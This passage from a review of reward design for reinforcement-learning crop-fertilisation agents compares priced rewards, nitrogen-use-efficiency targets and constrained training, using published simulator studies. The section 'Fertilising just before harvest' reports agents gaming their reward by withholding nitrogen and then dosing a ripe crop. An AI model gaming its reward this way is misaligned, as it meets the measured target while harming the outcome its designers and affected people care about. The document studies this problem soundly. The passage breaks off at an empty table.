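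This is an extreme case of the indifference problem, and any realistic price for nitrogen would have prevented it. At the market price, the policy loses about 14,000 dollars per hectare.

A penalty on leaching would not always have been enough. In Zaragoza, the free-nitrogen agent applied 10,640 kilograms, and the simulator recorded no leaching before harvest. A penalty of five points per kilogram leached would therefore not have reduced the agent's reward. Only a penalty on the fertiliser itself, or on the nitrogen left in the soil, would have stopped it.

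The leaching-penalty agent's result is harder to explain, because it leached 39 kilograms and the profit agent leached 36. Part of the reason may be that the two rewards also penalise water differently. The profit reward deducts the equivalent of 7 kilograms of grain per millimetre of water and the leaching reward deducts 5, and the leaching-penalty agent used more water. But the leaching-penalty agent scored 1,651 on its own reward, and the profit agent's policy scores 1,673 on it, so training also missed a better policy. Tao and colleagues evaluated one trained policy per reward and warn that random starting conditions affect the result. Differences of a few kilograms between their policies are therefore weak evidence about the effects of the rewards.

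### When one loss falls and another rises

Nitrogen escapes by several routes, and penalising loss by one route can increase loss by another. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties*, tested this on simulated Michigan maize with a reward of 0.2 per kilogram of yield, minus 2 per kilogram of nitrogen and 2 per millimetre of water. They added a penalty of 30 per kilogram leached, 100 per kilogram of nitrous oxide, or both.

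| | Leaching charge only | Nitrous oxide charge only | Both charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (kg/ha) | 11,190 | 10,549 | 11,305 |
| Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | 140 | 140 | 180 |
| Water applied (mm) | 310 | 270 | 300 |
| Leaching (kg/ha) | 0.0009 | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) | 0.314 | 0.223 | 0.251 |
| Return on its own reward | 1,338 | 1,267 | 1,272 |

Each agent with a single penalty did best on the loss it was penalized for and worst on the other. The agent with both penalties fell between the other two on both losses. Advocates of putting every effect in one reward would predict this, since an agent has no incentive to reduce a loss its reward omits. The quantities are small, however. Even at a weight of 100, nitrous oxide reduced the return of the agent with both penalties by only 25 points, about 2%.

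The third agent also fell short of the best policy for its reward. The leaching-only policy scores about 1,307 when the reward also charges for its nitrous oxide, more than the 1,272 of the agent trained with both charges. As in Florida, adding the right term did not guarantee a better policy, because the gain was smaller than the error in training.

The researchers then warmed the simulated season by up to 3 degrees and compared the policy trained on the original weather with policies retrained for each temperature, over 300 random seasons. The original policy used on average 149% more nitrogen and 341% more water than the retrained ones. Retraining cut leaching substantially but raised nitrous oxide emissions, though the statistical model used to estimate those emissions was rather imprecise. Wang and colleagues had not expected the increase and attribute it partly to the reward, under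 which savings on fertiliser, water and leaching outweighed the additional emissions.

People who favour pricing can answer that the agent did its job. If a kilogram of nitrous oxide is worth 100 points, the exchange was good, and if the result looks wrong, the weight was too low. But the researchers discovered what that weight implied only after training. They had chosen the weights, 30 and 100, by trying several combinations on the 2012 season and keeping the one with the best results, so they were not an independent estimate of damage.

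Raising the price of an effect does not always change what the designer expects. In their Iowa study, Wang and colleagues varied the leaching weight from zero to 50 times the price of nitrogen. The agent applied the same total amount of nitrogen at every weight, but at higher weights it avoided fertilising on rainy days, so leaching fell. This is a good outcome for a designer worried about leaching, since the crop kept its fertiliser, but the charge did not reduce total nitrogen use or the emissions from making fertiliser, as a designer might also have hoped.

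### How an agent learns to do nothing

A priced reward can also fail in the opposite direction. Tao and colleagues repeated their training with only the 12 of the simulator's 28 variables that a farmer could observe, such as rain, soil moisture and growth stage. They tried different network sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, but every agent learned to apply no nitrogen or water on any day.

The long wait between costs and income probably contributes. An agent that starts by choosing at random among the 25 daily actions spends an average of $76 a day, or about $12,000 over 160 days, on a crop worth less than $1,800. Early in training, it finds that applying less always helps, down to applying nothing.

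To move away from applying no fertilizer, the agent must discover that a few well-timed doses are worth their cost. A dose of 40 kilograms costs as much as 200 kilograms of grain. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Tao and colleagues used, grain harvested 100 days later counts for 37% of its value, so the dose must add about 550 kilograms of grain to cover its cost. CropGym's weekly rewards for growth shorten this delay only a little, because wheat forms its grain late in the season.

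Delay alone doesn't explain this, since agents that observed all 28 variables faced the same costs and discounting and learned to fertilise. The missing variables included the nitrogen stress index and the amount leached. Without them, a dose that a nitrogen-deficient crop needs can look the same to the agent as one that is wasted. If such doses lose money on average, the agent learns to avoid them all.

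Researchers have found ways around this without changing the prices. Tao and colleagues trained a second network to copy the decisions of the fully informed agent using only the 12 observable variables. In Florida the copy earned 1,408 dollars, compared with 1,425 for the original. Wang and colleagues gave their Iowa agent ten observable variables and a memory of the past five days, and it applied 180 kilograms of nitrogen. An agent with the same variables and reward but no memory applied 560 kilograms for a slightly smaller harvest. Poor information can therefore raise the dose as well as lower it, so a designer who sees a strange dose should check what the agent observes before changing the reward weights.

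### What nitrogen damage costs

The most common objection to pricing is that nobody knows the right prices. Markets value grain and fertiliser, but they put no figure on clean groundwater. The weights in use bear this out. Converted into kilograms of grain, they are:

| Reward | Per kg applied | Per kg leached | Per kg emitted as nitrous oxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweg and colleagues, β = 10 | 10 | – | – |
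| Wu and colleagues (whole plant) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Tao and colleagues, profit | 5 | – | – |
| Tao and colleagues, leaching penalty | 5 | 25 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Iowa, 2020 prices | 4.8 | 19 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Michigan | 10 | 150 | 500 |

The price of a kilogram of leached nitrogen varies by a factor of 150, and published estimates of damage can narrow that range. *Estimation of incidence and social cost of colon cancer due to nitrate* puts the health cost of nitrate in European drinking water at about 0.15 euros per kilogram of nitrogen applied to winter wheat, against a net benefit of 1.8 euros from the fertiliser. It assumes that 10 to 20% of the nitrogen reaches the depth of private wells, so each kilogram that does so costs 0.75 to 1.50 euros, or 6 to 12 kilograms of grain at the study's wheat price. Wu and colleagues' price is below this range, which itself works best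 as a minimum because it covers only colon cancer and leaves out damage to rivers and coasts.

In the same study's European figures, a kilogram of pure nitrogen cost as much as 5 to 6 kilograms of wheat. Overweg and colleagues equated a β of 1 in CropGym with the farmer's own cost, because fertiliser and wheat had similar prices by weight. But if CropGym's doses are kilograms of nitrogen, as their size suggests, fertiliser cost accounts for about half of the β of 10, and the allowance for the environment is smaller than it appears.

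*Evaluating the holistic costs and benefits of corn production systems in Minnesota* puts the climate cost of the resulting nitrous oxide at 0.235 dollars per kilogram of nitrogen applied. At its carbon price of 42.55 dollars per tonne, emissions from manufacturing the fertiliser add another 0.17 dollars per kilogram. Including both costs would raise Tao and colleagues' nitrogen weight from 0.79 to about 1.20, roughly halfway to the doubled price at which the Florida agent cut its dose from 200 to 160 kilograms.

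Carbon prices vary widely. *Footprints in Action*, an account of the University of Virginia's nitrogen and carbon footprints, cites US government estimates from 14 to 74 dollars per tonne, depending on the discount rate. A kilogram of nitrogen emitted as nitrous oxide warms the climate about as much as 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so at these carbon prices its damage equals the value of 38 to 200 kilograms of maize in Florida. Wang and colleagues' weight implies 500 kilograms, which would require a carbon price of about 184 dollars per tonne. This is far above the range in *Footprints in Action* but close to the 190 dollars that the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023.

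Some of the disagreement is about values, so better measurement cannot resolve it. *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* scales the cost of a kilogram of surplus nitrogen with national income. A reward that used this price would penalize an agent less for the same pollution in a poorer country.

An error in the price of leaching makes little difference to the choice among Tao and colleagues' six Florida policies. If a regulator charged the farmer for each kilogram of nitrogen leached, the profit policy would still come out ahead of the other five at any charge from zero to about 27 dollars, the value of 170 kilograms of grain. That range covers every leaching price in the table. People who disagree about the value of clean water by a factor of 100 would still choose the same policy from this group. The policies that leach much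 more also earn less, and the only one that leaches less saves about a kilogram. An agent trained at a high price might find a policy outside the group.

Field evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty*, Palmero, Davidson and colleagues (2026) analysed fertiliser trials across the US Corn Belt. They estimate that cutting nitrogen by 12 to 16% from the yield-maximising rate would reduce leaching by 13% and nitrous oxide emissions by 10%, while lowering expected yield by about 0.5 to 1.4%. They value the social benefit at 230 to 530 million dollars, which makes the cut worthwhile even at the lower estimate.

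The trials also show that prices are only part of the uncertainty. The most profitable rate averaged 180 kilograms per hectare, and at a typical site the 95% interval for that rate was 46% as wide as the rate itself. Farmers often apply more than advisers recommend in case the crop needs more that season. A reward based on average profit doesn't account for this fear of applying too little, so an agent may recommend rates that farmers refuse to use.

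### Newer rewards

*Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) keeps Tao and colleagues' dollar weights for grain, nitrogen and water in its reward and adds a charge for leaching. Its innovations are in how the agent explores and handles noisy measurements.

*NDRL*, the Xinjiang cotton study of December 2025, moves away from prices. It criticises earlier rewards for penalising every application equally whether or not the crop needed it. One agent drafts a plan for water and nitrogen, and another refines it day by day. The refining agent's reward is the simulated yield, plus a bonus for an above-average application when the crop is under stress, or minus a penalty for one when it is not. The drafting agent loses 5,370 points if the season's total reaches 537 millimetres of water or 250 kilograms of nitrogen.

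In the 2024 simulation, this produced 7,913 kilograms of cotton per hectare from 264 kilograms of nitrogen, while an agent trained with a standard method produced 7,802 from 300. The agents used nitrogen more efficiently than the standard one but still exceeded the limit of 250 that the penalty should have enforced. As the stress terms are written, when the crop lacks only water or only nitrogen, an above-average application of either earns both the bonus and the penalty, which cancel. The reward also has no term for leaching or emissions, so a policy that fertilizes a stressed crop just before heavy rain is not penalized for the nitrate lost.

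*Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to pricing every effect in one reward. Its system gives maize growers in South Asia weekly advice, using a search algorithm and the crop simulator APSIM instead of a trained agent. It maximises the value of the grain minus the costs of fertiliser, water and labour, and minus "shadow costs" for waterlogging, excess nitrogen, deep drainage, leaching and loss of soil carbon. The soil carbon term gives the soil a value beyond the current harvest, which yield and profit rewards do not.

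Even this list has no term for nitrous oxide, and its measure of excess nitrogen compares each day's dose with what the crop needs on that day alone. If a farmer spreads 60 kilograms to feed the crop for three weeks and the crop needs 3 kilograms on the first day, the formula counts 57 as excess. Charan and colleagues also use limits on each dose as well as prices. Language models set these limits from the agronomic literature, and the algorithm then searches only within them. The limits are partly meant to stop the algorithm from choosing unrealistically large nitrogen doses that raise the simulated yield.

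## The view that a better indicator should be rewarded

Under a priced reward, any harm is acceptable if it brings in enough grain, and the designer has to know what each harm is worth. Baja and colleagues try to avoid both problems by rewarding nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) and nitrogen surplus, which agronomists already use to judge a field. Their agent earns nothing for its yield until both indicators fall within a set range.

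### A fault on either side

Yield, profit and nitrogen loss are one-sided measures. An agent rewarded for yield always gains from more grain, and one penalized for nitrogen loss always gains from losing less nitrogen. Only a second reward term of the right size keeps either agent from pursuing its objective too far.

NUE and surplus can each be too high or too low. Over-fertilising lowers NUE and raises the surplus. Under-fertilising raises NUE and lowers the surplus, eventually to the point where the crop depletes the soil's nitrogen reserve. The designer therefore needs to know the acceptable range for each indicator, but not how many kilograms of grain a kilogram of nitrate is worth.

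The indicators are also easy to calculate. Measuring leaching takes instruments below the root zone, whereas calculating NUE takes only the amounts of nitrogen that went onto the field and left in the grain. Baja and colleagues follow a textbook rule that a reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A nitrogen balance fits this rule because it lets the agent choose the fertilizer dates and doses.

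The NUE range of 0.5 to 0.9 comes from the EU Nitrogen Expert Panel. *Nitrogen Use Efficiency (NUE)* (Oenema, Brentrup and colleagues, 2015) gives the panel's reasons. Average practice reaches the lower limit in many cropping systems. Some loss is unavoidable, so a harvest that removes more than 90% of the nitrogen supplied is probably drawing on nitrogen already in the soil. The panel also caps the nitrogen surplus at 80 kilograms per hectare. Because farms also have to produce food, it sets a minimum harvest of 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

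Baja and colleagues halved the surplus cap to 40 kilograms to find policies that reduce the surplus further. They also replaced the minimum harvest with a bonus for yield.

### How the reward works

The agent receives its reward at harvest:

R = φ_NUE × φ_surplus + Y

The first two terms score the indicators, and neither can fall below 0 or rise above 1:

φ_NUE = 1 − (|NUE − 0.7| − 0.2)

φ_surplus = 1 − (|surplus − 20| − 20) / 100

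In the first formula, 0.7 is the middle of the desirable NUE range and 0.2 is half its width. The score is 1 when NUE is between 0.5 and 0.9, and falls by 0.01 for every 0.01 outside that range. The surplus score is 1 between 0 and 40 kilograms and falls by 0.01 for every kilogram outside that range. Because the two scores are multiplied, a perfect score on one indicator cannot make up for a zero on the other.

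Y is the yield on a scale where 0 is the yield of an unfertilised crop on nitrogen-poor soil and 1 is the average potential yield. The agent receives Y only if both scores equal 1. Judging from the rewards published for different yields, the scale runs from about 5.9 to 9.5 tonnes per hectare.

Suppose a field receives 220 kilograms of fertiliser nitrogen and another 20 from seed and the atmosphere, and the grain removes 187. NUE is 187/240, or 0.78, which scores 1. The surplus is 53 kilograms, 13 over the cap, which scores 0.87. The agent gets no yield bonus, so its reward is the product of the two scores, 0.87.

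Now suppose the agent applies 20 kilograms less, the yield is 9.4 tonnes and the grain removes 183 kilograms of nitrogen. NUE is 0.83 and the surplus is 37, so both scores are 1. The yield bonus is (9.4 − 5.9)/3.6, or 0.97, and the small change in fertiliser has more than doubled the reward, to 1.97.

Almost all of that increase comes from crossing the cap. At a surplus of 41 kilograms the reward would have been 0.99, so going over the cap by one kilogram lowers the reward about as much as losing three and a half tonnes of grain. An optimiser with perfect foresight therefore keeps the surplus just under the cap. In the experiments of Baja and colleagues, such an optimiser had a median surplus of 39.9 kilograms on every soil they tried. Because the cap had become the target, it matters a great deal whether 40 kilograms is the right limit.

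The range is also narrower than it looks. A field supplied with 210 kilograms of nitrogen reaches an NUE of 0.9 at a surplus of 21 kilograms, and a surplus of 40 corresponds to an NUE of 0.81. The lower limits on NUE and surplus therefore have no effect, and the agent must keep the surplus between 21 and 40 kilograms, a range of 19 kilograms. The panel's own cap of 80 would widen that range to 59 kilograms.

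### Four rewards on the same wheat field

Baja and colleagues tested the reward on winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands, using the WOFOST simulator. Each week the agent could apply between 0 and 80 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in steps of 10. Training used randomly generated weather, and the tests used real weather from 1983 to 2021. They trained the NUE agent ten times from different random starting points. Since the reward came only at harvest, they added a small bonus during training for encountering unfamiliar conditions.

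Three other agents learned from rewards based on earlier studies. The relative-yield agent used the CropGym reward with a β of 10, the yield-minus-loss agent used the weights from Tao and colleagues' leaching-penalty reward, and the profit agent used a reward based on Dutch grain and fertiliser prices.

There were also two baselines. The standard schedule, taken from a Dutch field experiment, applies 220 kilograms in three doses on fixed dates. The optimiser is given the coming season's weather and searches for the three doses that score highest on the NUE reward. The table gives medians over the test years and training runs.

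| Policy | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | NUE | Nitrogen lost (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) | Score on NUE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUE agent | 190 | 9.43 | 27 | 0.87 | 43 | 1,440 | 0.99 |
| Relative-yield agent | 210 | 9.61 | 50 | 0.79 | 48 | 1,460 | 0.85 |
| Yield-minus-loss agent | 140 | 9.05 | −11 | 1.07 | 35 | 1,390 | 0.56 |
| Profit agent | 290 | 9.93 | 120 | 0.61 | 46 | 1,490 | 0.19 |
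| Standard schedule | 220 | 9.61 | 53 | 0.78 | 45 | 1,490 | 0.86 |
| Optimiser | 202 | 9.73 | 40 | 0.83 | 38 | 1,490 | 2.05 |

The results follow the rewards closely. The yield-minus-loss agent lost the least nitrogen, but largely by withholding fertiliser. The profit agent left a surplus three times the cap. Of the four agents, only the NUE agent had a median surplus between 0 and 40. It used 30 kilograms less fertiliser than the standard schedule and produced about 150 kilograms less grain.

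The effect on pollution is much less clear. The NUE agent's surplus was 93 kilograms below the profit agent's, but it lost only about 4 kilograms less nitrogen to leaching and denitrification. It also lost about 4 kilograms less than the standard schedule, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.30). The smaller surplus could plausibly reduce pollution after harvest, since nitrogen left in the straw and soil may still escape then, but the simulation ends at harvest and cannot confirm this.

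The reward does not include leaching directly. In the invented field used earlier, which receives a single spring dose, the NUE reward would lead to a dose of 200 kilograms, because any smaller dose raises NUE above 0.9. The yield agent chose the same dose, and 40 kilograms leached. In that field, rewarding NUE prevents soil mining but does not reduce leaching into the groundwater compared with rewarding yield.

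### What the profit agent paid for nitrogen

The profit agent applied 70 kilograms more nitrogen than the standard schedule but earned the same median profit. On this flat part of the yield curve, the extra fertiliser produced only about 320 kilograms of grain. That grain was worth 58 euros at the wheat price used in the reward, and the cost of the fertiliser offset part of that.

How much it used up depends on the price of nitrogen, which Baja and colleagues may have misread. They took Dutch prices for 2020 of 181.67 euros per tonne of wheat and 20.49 euros per 100 kilograms of "N fertilizer". *Fertilizer prices have not yet budged* (van der Boom, 2020) gives an April price of 22.55 euros per 100 kilograms of calcium ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser in the Netherlands, and *Fertilizer prices in calmer waters* (Bakker, 2020) gives 17.20 euros for late August. Since 20.49 lies between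 these, it is almost certainly the price for the fertiliser product, not for the nitrogen in it. Calcium ammonium nitrate is 27% nitrogen, so a kilogram of nitrogen cost about 76 cents.

The agents' doses are in kilograms of nitrogen. If the reward deducted 20 cents per kilogram, nitrogen cost the agent about a quarter of its market price, equivalent to 1.1 kilograms of grain per kilogram of nitrogen instead of 4.2. We cannot tell from the published profits which price the researchers used, because those profits are 210 to 255 euros per hectare lower than the formula gives with the printed prices. The researchers seem to have subtracted some other cost as well.

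At 20 cents per kilogram, the additional 70 kilograms cost 14 euros and leave a gain of 44 euros. At 76 cents, they cost 53 euros and leave a gain of 5 euros. An agent trained with the market price would have had almost no reason to exceed the standard schedule by so much. Some of the profit agent's large surplus may therefore come from a wrong weight rather than from the pursuit of profit, which weakens the experiment as an argument against profit rewards.

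*To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025), by the same group, used the same price tables but chose a different rate, setting a kilogram of nitrogen equal to 2 kilograms of wheat. The agent was also charged for each trip to the field and each crop measurement, and could apply no more than 200 kilograms of nitrogen in a season. An error in a price is easy to make and hard to notice in the finished policy, which is one argument for indicators that need no prices.

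### Fertilising just before harvest

Agents could also exploit the new reward. In early experiments, Baja and colleagues found that agents held back nitrogen during the season and then fertilised shortly before harvest. The researchers call this reward hacking and describe it as unrealistic and potentially harmful.

Under this formula, a late dose of fertiliser can raise the reward. Suppose a field has received 110 kilograms of nitrogen by July and the ripening grain contains 150. The crop has drawn heavily on the soil, so NUE is 1.36, the surplus is −40, and the reward would be about 0.32. If the agent spreads another 70 kilograms the week before harvest, the wheat can use hardly any of it, but the supply rises to 180. NUE drops to 0.83 and the surplus rises to 30. Both scores are now perfect, and the agent also receives the yield bonus. The 70 kilograms of fertiliser remain in the soil,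 with no crop to absorb them before the autumn rain.

NUE and surplus depend on how much nitrogen entered the field, but not on when. In a normal season this matters little, because farmers have no reason to fertilise a ripe crop. The agent did have a reason, because the reward penalised supplying too little nitrogen as well as too much.

Baja and colleagues closed the loophole by restricting the agent's actions, without changing the reward. They allowed at most four applications per season, and only between crop emergence and flowering. These limits held in training. They also rule out some policies that would score higher without exploiting the loophole, such as frequent small doses, which crops absorb well but which take too much labour.

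### Soil mining in ten years out of 39

Even with these limits, the NUE agent went over the soil-mining threshold of 0.9 in 10 of the 39 test years. The standard schedule and the relative-yield agent stayed within the NUE range every year.

The agent's median reward of 0.99 is consistent with this. Any season within both ranges scores at least 1, so the agent missed the target in at least half of the tested seasons. Most of those misses were probably narrow, because a reward just below 1 means an indicator was only just outside its range. Baja and colleagues call the policy close to optimal, which is fair for the amounts of nitrogen, but the optimiser's median reward was twice as high.

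Weather explains much of the difference. The agent has to apply fertiliser before it knows how much the crop will take up, and the harvest can easily vary by more than the 19 kilograms that the target allows. In 2020, the agent had applied 190 kilograms when extreme rain on the flowering date blocked uptake. The grain removed only about 140 kilograms, which left a surplus of roughly 70. The standard schedule, with its larger dose, would have left about 100.

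A surplus within the range does not guarantee that the soil keeps its nitrogen, either. Oenema and colleagues give the full balance as

supply = harvest + losses + change in the soil's stock

The surplus therefore has to cover the season's losses for the stock to hold steady. The NUE agent's median surplus was 27 kilograms and its median loss was 43, which suggests that the soil lost about 16 kilograms of nitrogen in a typical season, though subtracting medians gives only a rough figure. Under the standard schedule, the soil gained about 8 kilograms. Baja and colleagues halved the panel's cap to 40 kilograms, which is below the losses of every policy in the table except the optimiser and the yield-minus-loss agent. The reward may have encouraged slow soil depletion, which it was designed partly to prevent.

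### Whether the comparison was fair

The experiment scores every agent on the reward that only the NUE agent trained on, so the NUE agent predictably beat the other three on that score. Yields, losses and profits are more neutral evidence, and on these the NUE agent was roughly level with the standard schedule or slightly behind.

The choice of surplus cap affects the conclusion even more. Under the panel's original cap of 80 kilograms, the standard schedule and the relative-yield agent also pass at the median. Both arguably did better than the NUE agent by the panel's standards, because they met the NUE range in all 39 years and the NUE agent met it in 29. Real farms have more room for improvement than the standard schedule does. A survey of Dutch wheat growers that Baja and colleagues cite found an average surplus of about 78 kilograms, at an NUE of about 0.8.

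The other three agents also trained at a disadvantage. Baja and colleagues gave them two extra limits, on NUE and surplus, to give them a chance of meeting the environmental targets. In this kind of training, a penalty grows for as long as the agent breaks a limit, and a neural network learns to predict the violations. The network predicted them poorly, even with full data on the nitrogen entering and leaving the field, and the limits did not constrain the agents. The researchers conclude that such composite measures are hard to impose as limits and give a stronger signal in the reward.

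That conclusion may be premature, because the published formulas for the two limits appear to be reversed. They penalize the agent when NUE is between 0.5 and 0.9 and when the surplus is between 0 and 40, which are the desired ranges. This could be a misprint. But if the training code matched the formulas, the penalties pushed the three agents away from the target, and their results are weak evidence of how their rewards would perform alone.

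The relative-yield agent's result is the hardest to reconcile with the indicator view. Its reward has no term for the nitrogen balance, only a high penalty on fertiliser, yet it kept NUE within range every year and had a median surplus of 50 kilograms. A somewhat higher penalty would probably have brought its surplus below 40 kilograms, but the designer could only have found the right penalty by checking the trained policy's nitrogen balance. NUE may be more useful for testing a policy than for training one, because an agent that never trained on the indicator has had no opportunity to game it.

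### Agronomists' doubts about NUE as a target

Oenema and colleagues call the panel's numbers tentative and say that the right values depend on the crop, soil and climate, so the panel did not intend them as a universal objective. The numbers reflect European averages more than any estimate of damage. Around 2000, the mean nitrogen harvest and the mean nitrogen surplus on EU farmland were both about 80 kilograms per hectare. The panel's origins are also relevant to the values it chose. Fertilizers Europe, the industry's trade association, invited the panel's members and paid for its meetings, although most of the members were scientists.

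Different crops need different ranges. Olive groves yield less than 20 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and asparagus between 10 and 40, so neither can reach the panel's minimum harvest of 80. Leafy vegetables accumulate nitrate when they receive more fertiliser than they need, which increases the nitrogen in the harvest, and hence NUE, without producing more food.

Oenema and colleagues also recommend calculating NUE over a whole crop rotation rather than a single season, since one crop often uses nitrogen the previous one left behind. They consider soil mining beneficial when it takes up leftover nitrate that would otherwise wash away. It becomes harmful when it runs down the soil's nitrogen supply, as in the plots at Rothamsted in England that have gone without nitrogen fertiliser for more than 150 years and now provide only about 25 kilograms a year. The panel's ideal is a natural supply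 of roughly 50 to 150 kilograms.

The NUE agent's apparent soil mining over ten years may have been good farming, at least in the first year, because the simulated field started each season with 70 kilograms of nitrate per hectare. In a real field, the next crop would start with whatever was left, but the simulation reset the soil every season. The reward is the same whether a crop removes a harmful excess or exhausts the soil.

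The obvious fix is to include the change in soil nitrogen in the indicator. Godinot, Leterme and colleagues (2016), in *Indicators to evaluate agricultural nitrogen efficiency of the 27 member states*, tested such indicators on national data and found that the soil term made them more uncertain. A simulator can give the soil nitrogen stock exactly, so an agent could still train on it, but nobody could check the result as precisely in a field.

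Rewarding NUE can also conflict with keeping a farm in business. Baja and colleagues cite a study of 2,300 Polish farms growing winter wheat on light soils, where the strategies that stayed profitable generally involved soil mining. An agent trained on a reward that rules out soil mining may therefore recommend something these farmers cannot afford, and it cannot find the cheapest compromise because the reward contains no prices.

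### From indicator to regulation

A government that regulates by a nitrogen indicator faces many of the same problems as the designer of a reward, including where to draw the boundary of the farm. Oenema and colleagues point out that a farm's NUE usually rises when it moves part of its production elsewhere, for instance by buying feed. A dairy farmer under pressure to improve NUE could do so without reducing total pollution, because the losses from growing the feed would be counted at another farm.

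The panel recommends NUE mainly for monitoring, and some evidence supports that use. Average NUE on 16 Dutch dairy farms rose from 28% in 1998–2001 to 38% in 2010–2013. However, researchers were guiding these farms, so the improvement does not show how ordinary farms would respond to a binding target. Most of the farms also remained far outside the 50 to 90% range that the panel had drawn up for crops. A guide to sustainable-development indicators on indicators.report advises reading NUE together with measures such as the gap between actual and possible yields, and warns that any target range would need careful thought.

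The Scottish government has undertaken to examine a target for reducing emissions from nitrogen fertiliser, according to *Target setting for nitrogen use efficiency in Scotland* (Peters, Rock and colleagues, 2024). The report, published by ClimateXChange, recommends that the national accounts separate wasted nitrogen from nitrogen that farms reuse. It also recommends studying a target for the waste. Such a target would be closer to the harm than a ratio of harvest to supply, but it would again be one-sided, and the soil would need some other protection.

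In an interview with Food Ingredients First, Baja suggested that policymakers designing such rules could give an agent the objective of an optimal NUE and see which fertiliser practices it discovers. A regulator could also train an agent on a draft rule to look for loopholes, such as the pre-harvest dosing, before farmers have any money at stake.

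## The view that the reward can stay narrow inside firm limits

Baja and colleagues stopped the pre-harvest dosing by restricting when the agent could fertilise, without changing the reward. Some researchers would handle most environmental harm this way. The agent would maximise something simple, such as profit or energy saved, within firm limits that its designers set on what it may do or cause.

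### The case for limits

Farm regulators and engineers already use limits. Dutch rules cap the nitrogen fertiliser a farmer may apply, and Baja and colleagues cite them to justify the seasonal cap in their study of crop measurement. Engineers specify a maximum temperature for a server room and a minimum speed for a pump. A farmer or an agent can comply with a fertiliser cap without knowing how much grain a kilogram of nitrate is worth.

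Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022) make this argument for crops in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*. Yield, leaching and fertiliser have no common unit, so the weights in a combined reward are hard to choose. The researchers would reward profit, because it drives which practices farmers adopt, and express environmental rules as constraints.

Limits also suit harms that start abruptly. Servers run normally just below their maximum temperature and may fail several degrees above it. If the reward only subtracted a penalty for each degree, an agent could earn more reward by letting the servers overheat whenever electricity was expensive enough.

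### How training turns a limit into a price

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that

maximises J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected total of some measured cost over an episode, such as kilograms of nitrogen leached, and d is the limit. The standard way to solve this, the Lagrangian method, combines the return and the limit in one expression with a multiplier λ that cannot fall below zero:

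L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to the plain return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

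Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. The program then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of each adjustment to the multiplier. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy stays within it, so training determines how heavily violations are penalized.

In the invented field used earlier, suppose the reward is yield minus 5 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertiliser, and leaching may not exceed 10 kilograms. With λ at zero, the agent applies 175 kilograms of fertiliser and leaches 31. If η is 2, λ then rises to 41 and the best dose falls to 124, which leaches 15. The next adjustment raises λ to 52 and lowers the dose to 115. The process settles at a λ of 75 and a dose of 100, which leaches exactly 10 kilograms. A fixed penalty of 75 kilograms of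 grain per kilogram leached would have produced the same policy.

The final λ also measures how much the return would rise if the limit were loosened slightly, which is about 75 kilograms of grain for each extra kilogram of leaching allowed. The limit implies this exchange rate, though nobody had to choose it. The rate is several times the 6 to 12 kilograms that the cost of colon cancer alone would justify. A regulator can use this figure to decide whether the limit is worth keeping.

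### When a limit and a price give different policies

The charge and the limit match only while conditions stay the same. If fertiliser becomes free, an agent retrained with the charge of 75 raises its dose to 114 and leaches 13 kilograms. An agent retrained with the limit keeps its dose at 100, and its multiplier rises to 100. A charge fixes the farmer's cost per kilogram of pollution and lets the quantity vary, and a limit does the reverse.

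Weather increases the difference between the two. Suppose half of all seasons are dry and half are wet. At any dose, leaching is half the usual amount in a dry season and 1.5 times the usual amount in a wet one. The agent knows whether the season is dry or wet before it fertilises.

| Rule | Dose, dry | Dose, wet | Leached, dry | Leached, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 67 per kg leached | 131 | 87 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
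| Limit of 10 on the average | 131 | 87 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Limit of 10 in every season | 141 | 82 | 10 | 10 |

The limit on average leaching is equivalent to a single charge and allows more than 10 kilograms in every wet season. The limit on each season works like a charge of 48 in dry seasons and 76 in wet ones, so no single charge reproduces it. Both limits lead to the same average leaching, but the limit on each season yields about 11 kilograms less grain per season. That loss is worthwhile only if a bad year does disproportionate harm, for instance by making well water unsafe to drink.

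If the agent must fertilise before it knows the weather, a limit on average leaching permits a dose of 100, which leaches 15 kilograms in a wet season. To keep every season within the limit, the agent can apply no more than 82.

Another difference arises when the agent has only a few actions to choose from. Suppose it can apply 0, 60 or 120 kilograms in the original field. Facing a leaching charge, it applies 120 if the charge is below 94 and 60 if it is somewhat above. A dose of 120 leaches 14.4 kilograms and a dose of 60 leaches 3.6. Under an average limit of 10, the best policy chooses at random, applying 120 kilograms in 59% of seasons and 60 in the rest. It meets the limit on average but exceeds it in most seasons. No charge makes this random policy better for the agent than both fixed doses, and during training the multiplier that sets the charge may swing back and forth around 94.

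### Limits in crop simulators

CyclesGym, the training environment of Turchetta and colleagues, uses the Cycles simulator to model several years in a row. In the main experiments, the agent could apply up to 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each week to maize in Pennsylvania. Its reward was the value of the crop minus the cost of the nitrogen. The table gives average yearly profit in dollars per hectare for episodes of different lengths.

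| Policy | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
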